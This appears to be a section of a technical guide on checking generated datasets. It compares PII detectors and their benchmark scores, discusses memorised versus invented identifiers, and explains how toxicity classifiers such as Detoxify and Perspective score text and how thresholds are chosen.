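These scores all depend on which items the benchmark's makers marked as personal. Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested how far other people would agree with such labels. They annotated 200 documents, about half based on real ones, and divided the personal details into two classes. Mandatory items, such as passwords, are unsafe to share in any context. Whether contextual items are safe to share depends on who receives them and why. A phone number, for example, is harmless in a public directory but may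 not be in a medical record.

Their R-Score handles the two classes differently:

```
R-Score = coverage of mandatory items /
          (number of mandatory items + penalties)
```

Suppose a document has four mandatory items. A detector masks three completely and half of the fourth, so its coverage is 3.5. It also masks one contextual item completely, which adds no penalty (nor would leaving it unmasked), and half of another, which adds a penalty of 0.5. Masking part of a harmless sentence adds a penalty of 1. The score is 3.5 / (4 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.64.

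Large language models with file-editing tools had the highest mean score, 0.71. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, the same as the best of the other small token-labelling models, and the best GLiNER model scored 0.47. In addition, 85 people redacted passages from 48 of the documents. Their majority decisions scored 0.77, while the large models scored 0.81 on the same documents.

The participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone, but they redacted only 47.7% of the contextual items. Some people redacted nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any, so the 47.7% mostly reflects different ideas of privacy rather than carelessness.

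This disagreement can greatly change a recall figure. The part of the study that measured agreement covered 590 mandatory and 1,928 contextual items. The participants' average recall is 89% if the answer key contains only the mandatory items, but the same redactions score 57% if it contains both classes. Precision changes in the opposite direction, because a redacted contextual item counts as an error under the mandatory-only key and as correct under the combined key. A recall figure is therefore hard to use without the labelling rules.

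R-Score avoids the dispute by giving no credit for detecting contextual items in documents that also have mandatory ones. A detector could therefore get a perfect score while leaving every contextual item in those documents. Many quasi-identifiers, such as a town or a job, would probably count as contextual.

### Careless typing

People who type to a chatbot or a help desk often leave out capitals and punctuation, and a model that imitates them may do the same. Zafar and Nowaczyk filled templates with invented details to make 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones. The messy texts had slang, abbreviations, typos, missing punctuation or a mixture of two languages. The table shows recall for Presidio and for Qwen2.5-3B, which they prompted to extract PII:

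| | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| US social security numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Payment cards | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Locations | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |

Qwen missed 22.3% of the names in messy text, but it missed even more in tidy text, so messiness was not the cause. This result covers only one small model with one prompt, and the larger models in REDACT did much better than Presidio on partial names. Presidio missed no social security numbers because a regex finds a number in the standard format regardless of the surrounding text, but it missed email addresses spelled out in words, as other regexes do.

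Zafar and Nowaczyk count an item as found only if the detector also gives it the right type. Qwen often labelled payment cards as social security numbers, and it often marked a town as part of a longer address. Masking would have removed the information in both cases. The researchers treat Qwen's overall miss rate of 21.3% as data left exposed, but this overstates the danger. Their rule can also understate it, because any partial match counts as a find, even if half a name stays in the text.

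Other misses would have exposed people's personal information. None of the detectors handled invented towns such as "Kellieborough" well. Qwen returned an empty list for a slangy message that contained a full name and an ordinary email address, though a simple regex would have caught the address.

Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest running all three kinds of detector and merging the results, so that an item is missed only if every detector misses it. They did not test the combination, but the resume comparison by Yashwant and colleagues gives the idea some support, since adding an NER model caught the names that regexes had missed. Merging the results also combines the detectors' false positives.

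### When arithmetic looks like a date

False positives can damage a dataset full of numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 online tutoring sessions in which the tutoring company had masked personal information with Presidio and its own rules. In 65% of the messages with masks, at least one mask had replaced text that was not personal information, often part of a calculation. One student's answer to 9351 / 7 lost its decimals because the software misclassified them as a driving licence number.

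The team used a language model, with human checks, to restore the harmless text and replace the real personal details with invented ones. It then ran several detectors on the result:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.254 | 0.747 | 0.379 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic prompt | 0.887 | 0.760 | 0.818 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told which passages are mathematical | 0.888 | 0.764 | 0.821 |

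Presidio flagged 3,386 false dates in a dataset with only three real ones. With date detection switched off, its precision in this test would have been about 60% instead of 25%, and it would have missed at most three more items. Developers screening generated mathematics problems could check for this kind of error by counting the matches of each type and reading a few.

Nearly all of the improvement came from using a large language model instead of Presidio, because the basic prompt had already achieved it. Zhou and colleagues credit much of the improvement to prompts that take account of mathematics, but a prompt with general advice about mathematics slightly lowered Gemini's F1, to 0.796.

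The advantage is much smaller for privacy. Overall recall was almost the same, and Presidio found 72% of the personal details in the mathematical passages, while Gemini found 62%. A language model also helped to write the answer key, which may favour language-model detectors. Any detail that both the company's software and that model overlooked is missing from the key, so every recall figure is probably too high.

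The company's original masking had also missed at least 159 names. The team reproduced the problem with invented examples. Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not in "Hi Alex" without the comma.

### Why Privacy Filter scores 96% and 51%

OpenAI's announcement gives Privacy Filter an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual dataset. Independent tests have produced much lower figures, and so have some of OpenAI's own:

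| Test | Tested by | What counts | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | OpenAI | Tokens | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| PII-Masking-300k | OpenAI | Spans | | 0.926 |
| PII-Masking-300k, 2,000 texts | Uppala | Exact spans | 0.849 | 0.855 |
| SPY, medical and legal questions | OpenAI | Tokens | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| SPY, medical questions | Uppala | Exact spans | 0.818 | 0.464 |
| Synthetic financial documents | Uppala | Exact spans | 0.490 | 0.554 |
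| 100 synthetic forms | Sadani and Kumar | Items found | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| REDACT | Vats and colleagues | Any overlap | | 0.512 |

Part of the difference comes from whether the score counts tokens or exact spans. If a detector labels four of the five tokens in an address, it has found 80% of the tokens but no exact span. Counting exact spans instead of tokens lowers OpenAI's figure from 0.960 to 0.926. Uppala's lower score on the same dataset may come from a different sample or from different handling of the labels. OpenAI left out types that its model does not cover and removed some faulty labels before it calculated even its baseline figures.

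OpenAI also reports a corrected F1 of 97.4%. For this figure, a language model reviewed the cases in which Privacy Filter had flagged something the dataset did not label. It judged about 10,000 of these to be real PII, and OpenAI stopped counting them as false positives. Human reviewers checked 100 of them and agreed with the model on all 100. OpenAI tried a similar review of the items Privacy Filter had missed, but dropped it because people and the model agreed only 85% of the time. The correction is reasonable, but it could raise precision far more than it could change recall.

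Disagreement about what to label explains more of the gap. SPY labels the personal details of the person who asked the question but not those of anyone else in the text, so it counts an error when Privacy Filter flags the name of that person's doctor. After OpenAI trained the model further on a tenth of SPY's training examples, F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962. The gain probably came more from learning SPY's labelling rules than from getting better at recognising names. The retrained version would be worse for a developer who wanted the doctor's name removed.

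The ranking of detectors can reverse between datasets for similar reasons. Uppala found that Privacy Filter scored 0.855 on PII-Masking-300k, compared with 0.543 for GPT-4o, but only 0.464 on SPY's medical questions, compared with 0.702 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o found 95% of the personal details in the medical questions and Privacy Filter found 82%, but GPT-4o often marked the wrong span boundaries on PII-Masking-300k, which is more regular.

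The results by language are the hardest to explain. On texts that OpenAI generated to test it, Privacy Filter had a recall of 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic. Uppala reports an F1 of only 0.03 for Ukrainian and 0.04 for Persian, which share their scripts with Russian and Arabic. That test used a general NER benchmark of encyclopedia-like text and counted every person's name. Since OpenAI trained the model to flag private people, it may have been right to skip many of these names. This would help explain the low English score of 0.40 on the same benchmark, but not why Ukrainian and Persian scored so much lower. Anyone screening text in these languages has good reason to test the model first.

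The benchmarks' rules don't explain all the low scores. Sadani and Kumar used forms that came with Privacy Filter, such as pay slips and bank statements, and found that 24.9% of the true values were still in the text word for word after masking. Disagreements about boundaries or types can't account for these misses, although some of the values may fall outside the eight categories. The largest group of misses was addresses in languages other than English.

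OpenAI's stress tests help explain misses of this kind. The model found 32% of phone numbers presented with no other text, 92% when an introduction such as "This is my home landline number:" came before the number, and 57% when the same clue came after it. It found only 41% of addresses, even with an introduction. The model may therefore miss more in tables and forms, which often separate a value from its label, than in ordinary sentences. It had an advantage over regexes when OpenAI wrote the digits as words, with a recall of 67%.

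de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, advise developers to test the model on their own kind of text before they use it. They list "treating unredacted output as safe for release" as a potential misuse. A dataset publisher who runs the filter with its default settings and uploads whatever remains is doing exactly that.

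## Telling invented identifiers from those of real people

A phone number that a detector flags in generated text may not belong to anyone. If the number isn't in the seed document, the model either memorised it from its training text or invented it. An invented number may be unassigned, or it may happen to belong to someone.

Format doesn't distinguish memorised identifiers from invented ones, because phone numbers of both kinds can have the same area code and number of digits. Checksums don't help either, because an invented card number passes the Luhn test if its last digit happens to fit. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a model learned from a given record, can add evidence of memorisation, but it can't show whether an invented number belongs to someone.

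### How many of GPT-Neo's addresses were real

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, checked a model's output against part of its training text. They gave GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model, 5,000 prompts per run, such as an unfinished sentence ending "please send an email to". They collected every distinct string in the replies that had the format of an email address or a ten-digit phone number. Then they looked for each string in a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers. The list came from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are public and form part of the Pile, the corpus that GPT-Neo learned from. The table gives averages over three runs:

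| | Distinct strings | Found in the Enron list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1,632 | 27 | 1.7% |
| Phone numbers | 939 | 15 | 1.6% |

Counting every hit as a leak from the Enron emails would overstate the confirmed leaks about sixtyfold. But the number of real addresses could be higher than 27, because the list covers only Enron. The Pile contains millions of other real email addresses, and some of the other 1,605 strings may come from those.

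A model can generate an email address that matches a real one without copying it. Many Enron addresses have the form first.last@enron.com, so a model that has learned this pattern can combine a common first name and surname into a real employee's address. Makhlouf and colleagues count this as a leak, which is reasonable, since it exposes the employee's address either way.

The 1.7% also applies to only one model and one type of prompt. When the prompt was a blank email header, with nothing after "From:" and "To:", GPT-Neo produced 172 Enron addresses per run instead of 27. With that header, 0.3% of the addresses from the smallest model in the study were on the list, compared with 7.5% of those from the largest, GPT-J-6B. A developer generating office emails may get results closer to those for the blank header. Even GPT-J is small and old by current standards, so none of these percentages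 is a safe estimate for a dataset from a recent model.

The unmatched strings may also belong to people who appear nowhere in the training text. If one in ten of the 924 unmatched phone numbers were in service, about 92 would reach someone, six times as many as the 15 that matched. The study did not measure the true share.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found that invented email addresses can also match real ones. Their program, ProfileFoundry, invents people, each with a name, family, employer and history. It uses rules and lists of names rather than a language model, so it has no memorised addresses to repeat. Yet when a prototype gave these people realistic addresses of the form first.last at a public email provider, some could match real accounts exposed in data breaches.

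### Chatbots that gave out private numbers

Some private people have already received calls because a chatbot gave out their number. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish engineer, Fernando, who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026. The callers were trying to reach an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop, a car cleaner and other businesses. When Fernando could trace the mistake, the source was usually Google's Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT once gave his number to a cook looking for work at a restaurant. The callers lost some privacy too. One woman's message, which came with her name and photo, described a medical treatment she wanted.

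Fernando came to doubt that the chatbots were making the number up. Independent random guesses would almost never produce the same number eight times. The number may appear in training text, or on a web page that both chatbots found. Or its digits may form a simple sequence, such as 612 345 678, which models might tend to produce when they invent a Spanish mobile number, in which case the match would be a recurring coincidence.

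The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a similar case in Britain. A user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private person's number. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) reports that a software developer in Israel began to get customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number.

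Novak, a journalist, also asked five chatbots for his own phone number. Four refused to give out his private number. ChatGPT gave one that he had used for many years, apparently from a PDF of a records request he made to a US government agency in 2016. When he asked it for another number in California, it gave him the number of a different Matt Novak. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) cites a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 private people.

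These cases show that a wrong number can harm its owner even when the text around it is about someone else. A generated conversation that gives a stranger's mobile number as a pharmacy's helpline could do the same harm if a model learned the number from it. The cases are a poor guide to how often generated datasets contain real numbers, because chatbots can search the web and a model writing a dataset usually can't.

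### Identifiers that belong to nobody

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by not letting the model invent identifiers. A script can instead draw them from ranges that the responsible authorities never assign to anyone:

| | Safe values | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses and URLs | Domains ending in .example, and example.com, example.net and example.org | Easy to recognise as fake |
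| US phone numbers | 555-0100 to 555-0199 in each area code | Only 100 per area code |
| London phone numbers | 020 7946 0000 to 020 7946 0999 | Only 1,000 |
| IP addresses | 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255 | Only 256 |
| US social security numbers | Numbers starting with 9 | Some are real tax numbers |

Numbers in the last row can match real ones, because the US tax authority also issues nine-digit numbers starting with 9 to taxpayers who can't get a social security number. A script can avoid this by keeping the fourth and fifth digits between 00 and 49.

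Developers often use safe values for some identifiers and not for others. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, created 500 fictional biographies for a competition in making models forget personal data. The social security numbers started with 900, and each home address combined a street in one US state with a town and postcode in another. But the phone numbers were ten random digits, and the email addresses had the form firstname_lastname@me.com, a domain that Apple has used for its customers' email. In a real US phone number, both the area code and the three digits after it start with 2 to 9. About 64% of random ten-digit strings meet this condition, so roughly 320 of the 500 would have looked plausible. Many of those would have area codes that don't exist, but some could be real people's numbers.

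Selvam and Ghosh moved all of ProfileFoundry's email addresses to a domain ending in .example after they saw the overlap with breached accounts. The addresses can no longer belong to real people, but they are less realistic. A detector trained only on them might learn to look for ".example" and miss ordinary addresses. Selvam and Ghosh tell users who need ordinary domains to substitute their own and audit the result separately.

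No names are reserved for fictional use, but a publisher can leave names out of a dataset. Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, had GPT-5 write 15,099 letters from an epilepsy clinic, with markers such as @NAME@ and @ADDRESS@ in place of identifiers. GPT-5 returned an invented name, address and other details for each letter in a separate record, and a script inserted them for the team's own experiments. The public version keeps the markers, which other researchers can fill with their own fake details. The team reasoned that even if GPT-5 invented an identifier that resembled a real one, it "would never appear in the public dataset".

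This method also makes a detector's hits much easier to interpret. A letter with markers should contain no names or addresses, so any that a detector finds shouldn't be there, whether the person is real or invented. However, the markers protect only the details they replace. GPT-5 modelled the letters on ten real ones that the team had de-identified by hand, and any identifying information the team missed could reappear in many of the generated letters. The method suits this task unusually well because a model learning to extract how often a patient has seizures doesn't need the patient's name.

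### Checking against a list of real people

If a dataset must include full identities, its developers can compare them with a list of real people. Selvam and Ghosh did this for 100,000 of ProfileFoundry's invented adults using a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether an item is on a list.

A Bloom filter starts as a long row of zeros. For each person on the list, software joins the name and birth year into a key, such as "maria lopez|1961". Several hash functions each turn the key into a position in the row, for example 4, 19 and 52, and the software writes a 1 at each position. To check an invented Maria Lopez born in 1961, it looks at the same three positions. If any of them holds a 0, the key is definitely not on the list. If all three hold a 1, the key is probably on the list, although other people's keys may have filled those positions by chance.

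Selvam and Ghosh built their filter from 683,897 people on Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. They included people with a known birth date and at least five linked pages on Wikipedia or its sister sites. They made one set of keys from names and birth years and another from names and birth cities. They aimed for a false positive rate of one in 10,000.

The filter flagged 342 matches. If the software tested both keys for all 100,000 profiles, about 20 false positives would be normal, so most of the 342 probably share a name and either a birth year or a city with someone on the list. That is weak evidence of a link to a real person, since many people share common names. Selvam and Ghosh treat the flags as coincidences, and the way ProfileFoundry works supports this.

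The list leaves out almost everyone, because a private person such as Fernando is unlikely to have five linked pages. An invented profile with his name and birth date would therefore pass. The duplicates within ProfileFoundry give a rough idea of how common such matches could be. Out of about 5 billion possible pairs, seven profiles repeated another's full name and date of birth. Comparing the same profiles with a country of 50 million people would involve 5 trillion pairs and, at the same rate, about 7,000 matches. Real names are probably more varied than a program's, which would lower this figure, but probably not to near zero.

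Selvam and Ghosh did not check for private people. They point out that researchers have no comprehensive list they could use responsibly, and that building one would itself endanger people's privacy. Storing the list as a Bloom filter wouldn't make it safe to share. There are only about 6.4 billion possible US phone numbers, so anyone with a filter of real numbers could test every possible number and recover the whole list, along with some false positives.

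### Deleting every hit or keeping realistic fakes

For most generated datasets, deleting or masking every hit is probably the best policy, because nobody then has to work out which strings are real. Going by the GPT-Neo figures, more than 98% of the deleted strings would have had no confirmed match, but a dataset for teaching a model to summarise texts loses little when an email address is removed. Pseudonymisation, which replaces each hit with an invented identifier, brings back the risk of a chance match unless the new values come from a safe range.

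Datasets meant to teach models about personal information, such as *DialogPII*, are the exception. *Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.4 million generated records, including medical histories, financial records and text messages, with 55.1 million labelled details about invented people. The researchers used some of the records to train small models to remove whichever details a user chooses, or make them less specific. The best of these models had a full success rate of 72.5% on the standard test, compared with 70.3% for OpenAI's o3. On a harder test it scored 12.4%, slightly below GPT-5's 13.1%. These results are useful because the model is small enough to run on a user's own device, and they would be hard to achieve by training on records with the personal details blanked out.

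The team also checked whether the invented people matched real ones. It gave 100 full profiles to Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deep Research tool, which searches the web. The tool reported an exact match for three profiles and several possible matches for another 15, but the team found that other details, such as age or contact information, differed in all 18 cases. Five searches failed, and the tool classified the rest as fabricated. GPT-5 with web search then checked about 1,000 more profiles and found no real people.

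This is good evidence that the models were not copying whole identities from the web, but much weaker evidence about individual phone numbers and email addresses. The team checked whether each whole profile matched a real person, so a fake patient with a stranger's mobile number would pass. Most private mobile numbers are also hard to find by searching the web. Even if the checks were perfect, finding no real people among 1,000 profiles would not rule out a few thousand among 1.4 million.

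Developers of a dataset like Privasis could reduce this risk by publishing it as Gan and colleagues published their letters, with markers in place of phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers, and a script to fill them in. Users could then train on realistic text without the public copy containing anyone's number. But a model trained on the completed text could still memorise and repeat a number, so the script should use safe ranges wherever the task allows.

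## How toxicity classifiers score a text

People can disagree about whether a text is toxic, so toxicity classifiers learn from human ratings and predict how readers would judge a new text. The standard tool in research has been Perspective, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter training data for language models. The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, a set of three models from the company Unitary that developers can download and run themselves.

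### From a sentence to a score

One of the models in Unitary's *Detoxify* is built on RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing more text. The Detoxify model scores a sentence such as "You are an idiot" in four steps.

1. A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens and adds a marker at the start. Common words like these are usually one token each.
2. The encoder, RoBERTa, represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. It then adjusts every list twelve times to take account of the other tokens, so "idiot" ends up with different numbers here than in "Dostoevsky wrote *The Idiot*".
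3. A small output layer takes the numbers at the start marker, which by now reflect the whole sentence, and calculates one raw score for each category.
4. A sigmoid function converts each raw score *z* to a number between 0 and 1:

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

With made-up raw scores, the result might look like this:

| Category | Raw score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.4 | 0.80 |
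| Insult | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Threat | −5.0 | 0.01 |

The final scores don't have to add up to 1, because a text can be both toxic and insulting.

Perspective's newer model, described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), has no fixed tokenizer. It starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At each position it considers blocks of one to four bytes and blends them using learned weights, in effect forming its own word pieces. This makes it better at handling misspellings such as "1d10t", which a fixed tokenizer may break into meaningless fragments. The encoder and output layer then work much as they do in Detoxify. Jigsaw first used this model in December 2021 for ten newly added languages, while English stayed on an older one.

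Long texts are a problem for both tools. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An insult after that point would have had no effect on the score. RoBERTa is limited to about 512 tokens. Developers can split a long document and use the highest score of any part, but this produces more false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless passages, and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of harmless documents that have 20 passages.

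### Ten raters and one label

Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Jigsaw's *Research* lists about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, rated by 5,000 crowd workers, and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Perspective's newer model was trained on 38 million records. Jigsaw took these from the service's own traffic, translated them into several languages and had people label them. That dataset is not public.

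For the competition data, raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". "Toxic" meant a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that was somewhat likely to make the rater leave a discussion or stop sharing their views. At least ten people rated each Civil Comments text, and more than 100 rated some, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). About 8% of the comments received a toxic label.

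According to TensorFlow's description of the data, the raters did not see the comment each text was replying to. A reply such as "Yes, all of them" looks harmless on its own, whatever the question was. Developers have the same problem when they score a generated conversation one message at a time.

If seven of ten raters object to a comment, developers can set its training label to the fraction who objected, 0.7, or to the majority verdict, 1. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) compared the two kinds of label on Wikipedia comments that raters had checked for personal attacks. A model trained on fractions predicts what share of raters would object, while one trained on majority verdicts predicts how likely it is that most raters would object.

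The two types of model can give very different scores. Suppose 60% of raters reliably object to a comment. An accurate model of the first type gives it 0.6, while one of the second type gives it nearly 1. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would keep the comment using the first score and remove it using the second. Wulczyn and colleagues got better results with fractions. In their best type of model, the rank correlation between the scores and the share of raters who objected rose from 0.59 to 0.68, and the model also predicted the majority verdict slightly better. The public Civil Comments labels are also fractions, according to Hugging Face's *Civil Comments*.

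The fraction also depends on who the raters are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that, with other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. For people who often saw others being targeted, the odds were 0.78 times as high as for those who didn't. If raters in the comparison groups have a 50% chance of calling a comment toxic, the chance is about 62% for LGBTQ+ raters and 44% for raters who often saw others being targeted. A different group of ten raters could therefore have given the same comment a different label.

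### What a score of 0.8 means

Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub thread, gives "You are an idiot" as an example of a comment that may score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. According to a reply in the thread, Detoxify's scores are also probabilities. On this reading, a score measures how many people would find a text toxic, not how severe it is, so a mild insult that everyone notices can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

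Hartmann and colleagues dispute that Perspective's scores correspond to agreement among raters. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and they interpret a score as the model's confidence under that assumption. If they are right, a score of 0.8 is four times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. The chance that a text with this score is toxic then depends on the dataset:

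| Share of dataset that is toxic | Chance that a text scoring 0.8 is toxic |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 8% | 26% |
| 1% | 4% |

The calculation assumes that the texts otherwise resemble the ones Jigsaw used, so it is only a rough guide for generated text. Still, a developer who treats a score of 0.8 as "80% likely to be toxic" could be badly wrong about a mostly clean dataset. It is safer to use the scores only for ranking, and to read some of the texts near the threshold.

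### What each tool counts as harmful

Perspective and Detoxify are comment classifiers designed to find language that spoils a discussion. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists the categories toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and sexually explicit language. None of these covers polite but dangerous advice.

Safety classifiers cover a wider range of harms. OpenAI's free moderation model returns a flag and a score for each of 13 categories, which the company defines in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The table compares the categories that seem to fit some invented texts. The tool might not flag a text even if a category fits it.

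| Text | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation model |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | Toxicity, insult | Harassment |
| A hateful message about an ethnic group | Identity attack | Hate |
| A hateful message about chess players | Toxicity, insult | Harassment |
| Polite instructions for shoplifting | None | Illicit |
| A battle scene in a novel | None | Violence |
| A message from someone who plans to hurt themselves | None | Self-harm/intent |

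A developer who discards everything that OpenAI's model flags could therefore lose war novels and crime reports. The filter may also remove examples of good behaviour, such as refusals. OpenAI warns in its *Moderation* guide that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. Generated instruction data often includes refusals because developers want models to learn when to refuse.

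Other safety classifiers let developers supply their own definition of harm. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that take a written policy along with the text. Later open models for the same purpose include AprielGuard. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and software can turn this into a score using the probability the model assigns to each word. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The score measures how probable "unsafe" is relative to "safe" under that policy, and doesn't predict how many readers would object.

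A prompted judge is a general language model that a developer asks to assess the text. As with prompted PII detectors, the developer can write exceptions into the prompt, for example that the dataset is for crime fiction and that only abuse aimed at the reader counts. But this makes results harder to compare, because a small change to the prompt can change what the judge flags. Hartmann and colleagues make the same criticism of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, where whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition. They ask researchers who use a judge to publish its settings and system prompt. Without these, readers can't tell what counted as harmful when researchers claim that a judge removed all the harmful samples.

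### Choosing a threshold

The next table shows how the choice of threshold affects an invented dataset of 10,000 texts, of which 200 are toxic:

| Threshold | Toxic texts flagged | Recall | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 30% | 10 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 110 | 55% | 50 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 75% | 200 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 180 | 90% | 800 | 18% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 30 more toxic texts but also removes 600 more harmless ones. This may be a good trade for a generated dataset, since a model can easily write replacements. However, classifiers flag some groups' language more often than others', so a disproportionate share of those groups' harmless texts is lost.

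The reply in the GitHub thread suggests a threshold of 0.7 as a starting point for Detoxify. The commenting software in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* used Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scored higher, the software asked its writer to change it, and a moderator reviewed the new version if it still scored too high. A false positive there wasted a few minutes. If a dataset filter deletes texts automatically, nobody would notice a wrongly deleted text, and any toxic text the filter missed would go into the published data. The default for comment moderation is therefore little help in setting a threshold for a dataset filter.

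Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425 because it produced equal numbers of false positives and misses. Precision and recall were both 63%. In 100,000 typical Wikipedia comments, about 900 of which are attacks, the classifier would miss about 330 attacks and wrongly flag about 330 other comments. These errors cancel out in the total count of attacks, which suited a study of how common attacks are. The same threshold would work poorly for cleaning a dataset, because more than a third of the attacks would remain.

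### Removing the top 5%

The number of texts that a fixed threshold removes depends on how their scores are distributed. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports the effect of filtering C4, a filtered web corpus, by Perspective score. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the corpus, a threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 removed a further 63% of the corpus because so many web documents have low scores.

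A percentile cut instead removes a fixed share of the texts, starting with the highest scores. *Apertus* removed the top 5% of web documents in each of nine languages. To score each document, XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, converted it into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small two-layer network for each language then turned the embedding into a toxicity score.

The team trained the networks mainly on texts rated for five kinds of harm: bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, plus violence and abuse. It treated any rating above zero as toxic. For Chinese, it added comments labelled for sexual toxicity. Because toxic examples were scarce, it discarded harmless ones until each language's training set was half toxic.

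A percentile cut uses only the order of the scores, so it removes as many documents from a clean corpus as from a toxic one of the same size. The table compares a fixed threshold with a percentile cut on invented corpora of 10,000 documents. The fixed threshold catches 75% of toxic documents and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The percentile cut has the advantage of a perfect classifier, which ranks every toxic document above every harmless one.

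| Toxic documents | Removed by fixed threshold | Toxic documents left | Removed by 5% cut | Toxic documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 273 | 25 | 500 | 0 |
| 800 | 784 | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 1,660 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |

The percentile cut, which removes the highest-scoring 5% of documents, discards 400 harmless documents from the cleanest corpus and leaves 1,500 toxic ones in the most toxic corpus, even though the classifier ranks every document correctly. Running it again on the output would remove another 5%, even if none of the remaining documents were toxic.

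The *Apertus* team still had good reasons to use a percentile cut. Its nine networks were trained on different data, so a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in Polish and Italian, and a single threshold might have removed far more of one language than another. Training on data that was half toxic also makes the scores unreliable as probabilities in a corpus with few toxic documents. The team published its classifiers and the distribution of scores for each language, so others can examine where the cutoff fell in each.

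The "5% per language" filter applied to only part of the training data. The corpus has 1,811 languages, but the team built classifiers for only nine. It also exempted code, mathematics and two English web collections chosen for their educational value, which it considered already filtered. In the first stage of training, all the English web text came from one of those collections, so none of it went through the toxicity classifier.

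### When Perspective closes

Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate toxicity tool. The company will not help users move to another tool.

Perspective's results were already hard to reproduce. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a list of changes. They cite a test on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to test whether language models continue them with abuse. When researchers rescored the collection with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

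After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score a text with it. If a dataset's creators document only that they removed samples scoring above 0.5, later users won't be able to repeat the check. Dataset creators can reduce this problem by saving each sample's score, along with the date and threshold, before the end of December. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, which will let researchers compare new classifiers with Perspective. The archive can't replace missing scores for a generated dataset it doesn't include.

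Perspective has no single replacement. Discourse, which makes forum software, advises users of its Perspective plugin to switch to general language models. Dataset developers can also use Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation model or open safety classifiers such as Llama Guard. Hartmann and colleagues argue that no available classifier both has proper version control and states clearly what it measures and where that measure doesn't apply. For new projects, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated, clearly versioned open models.

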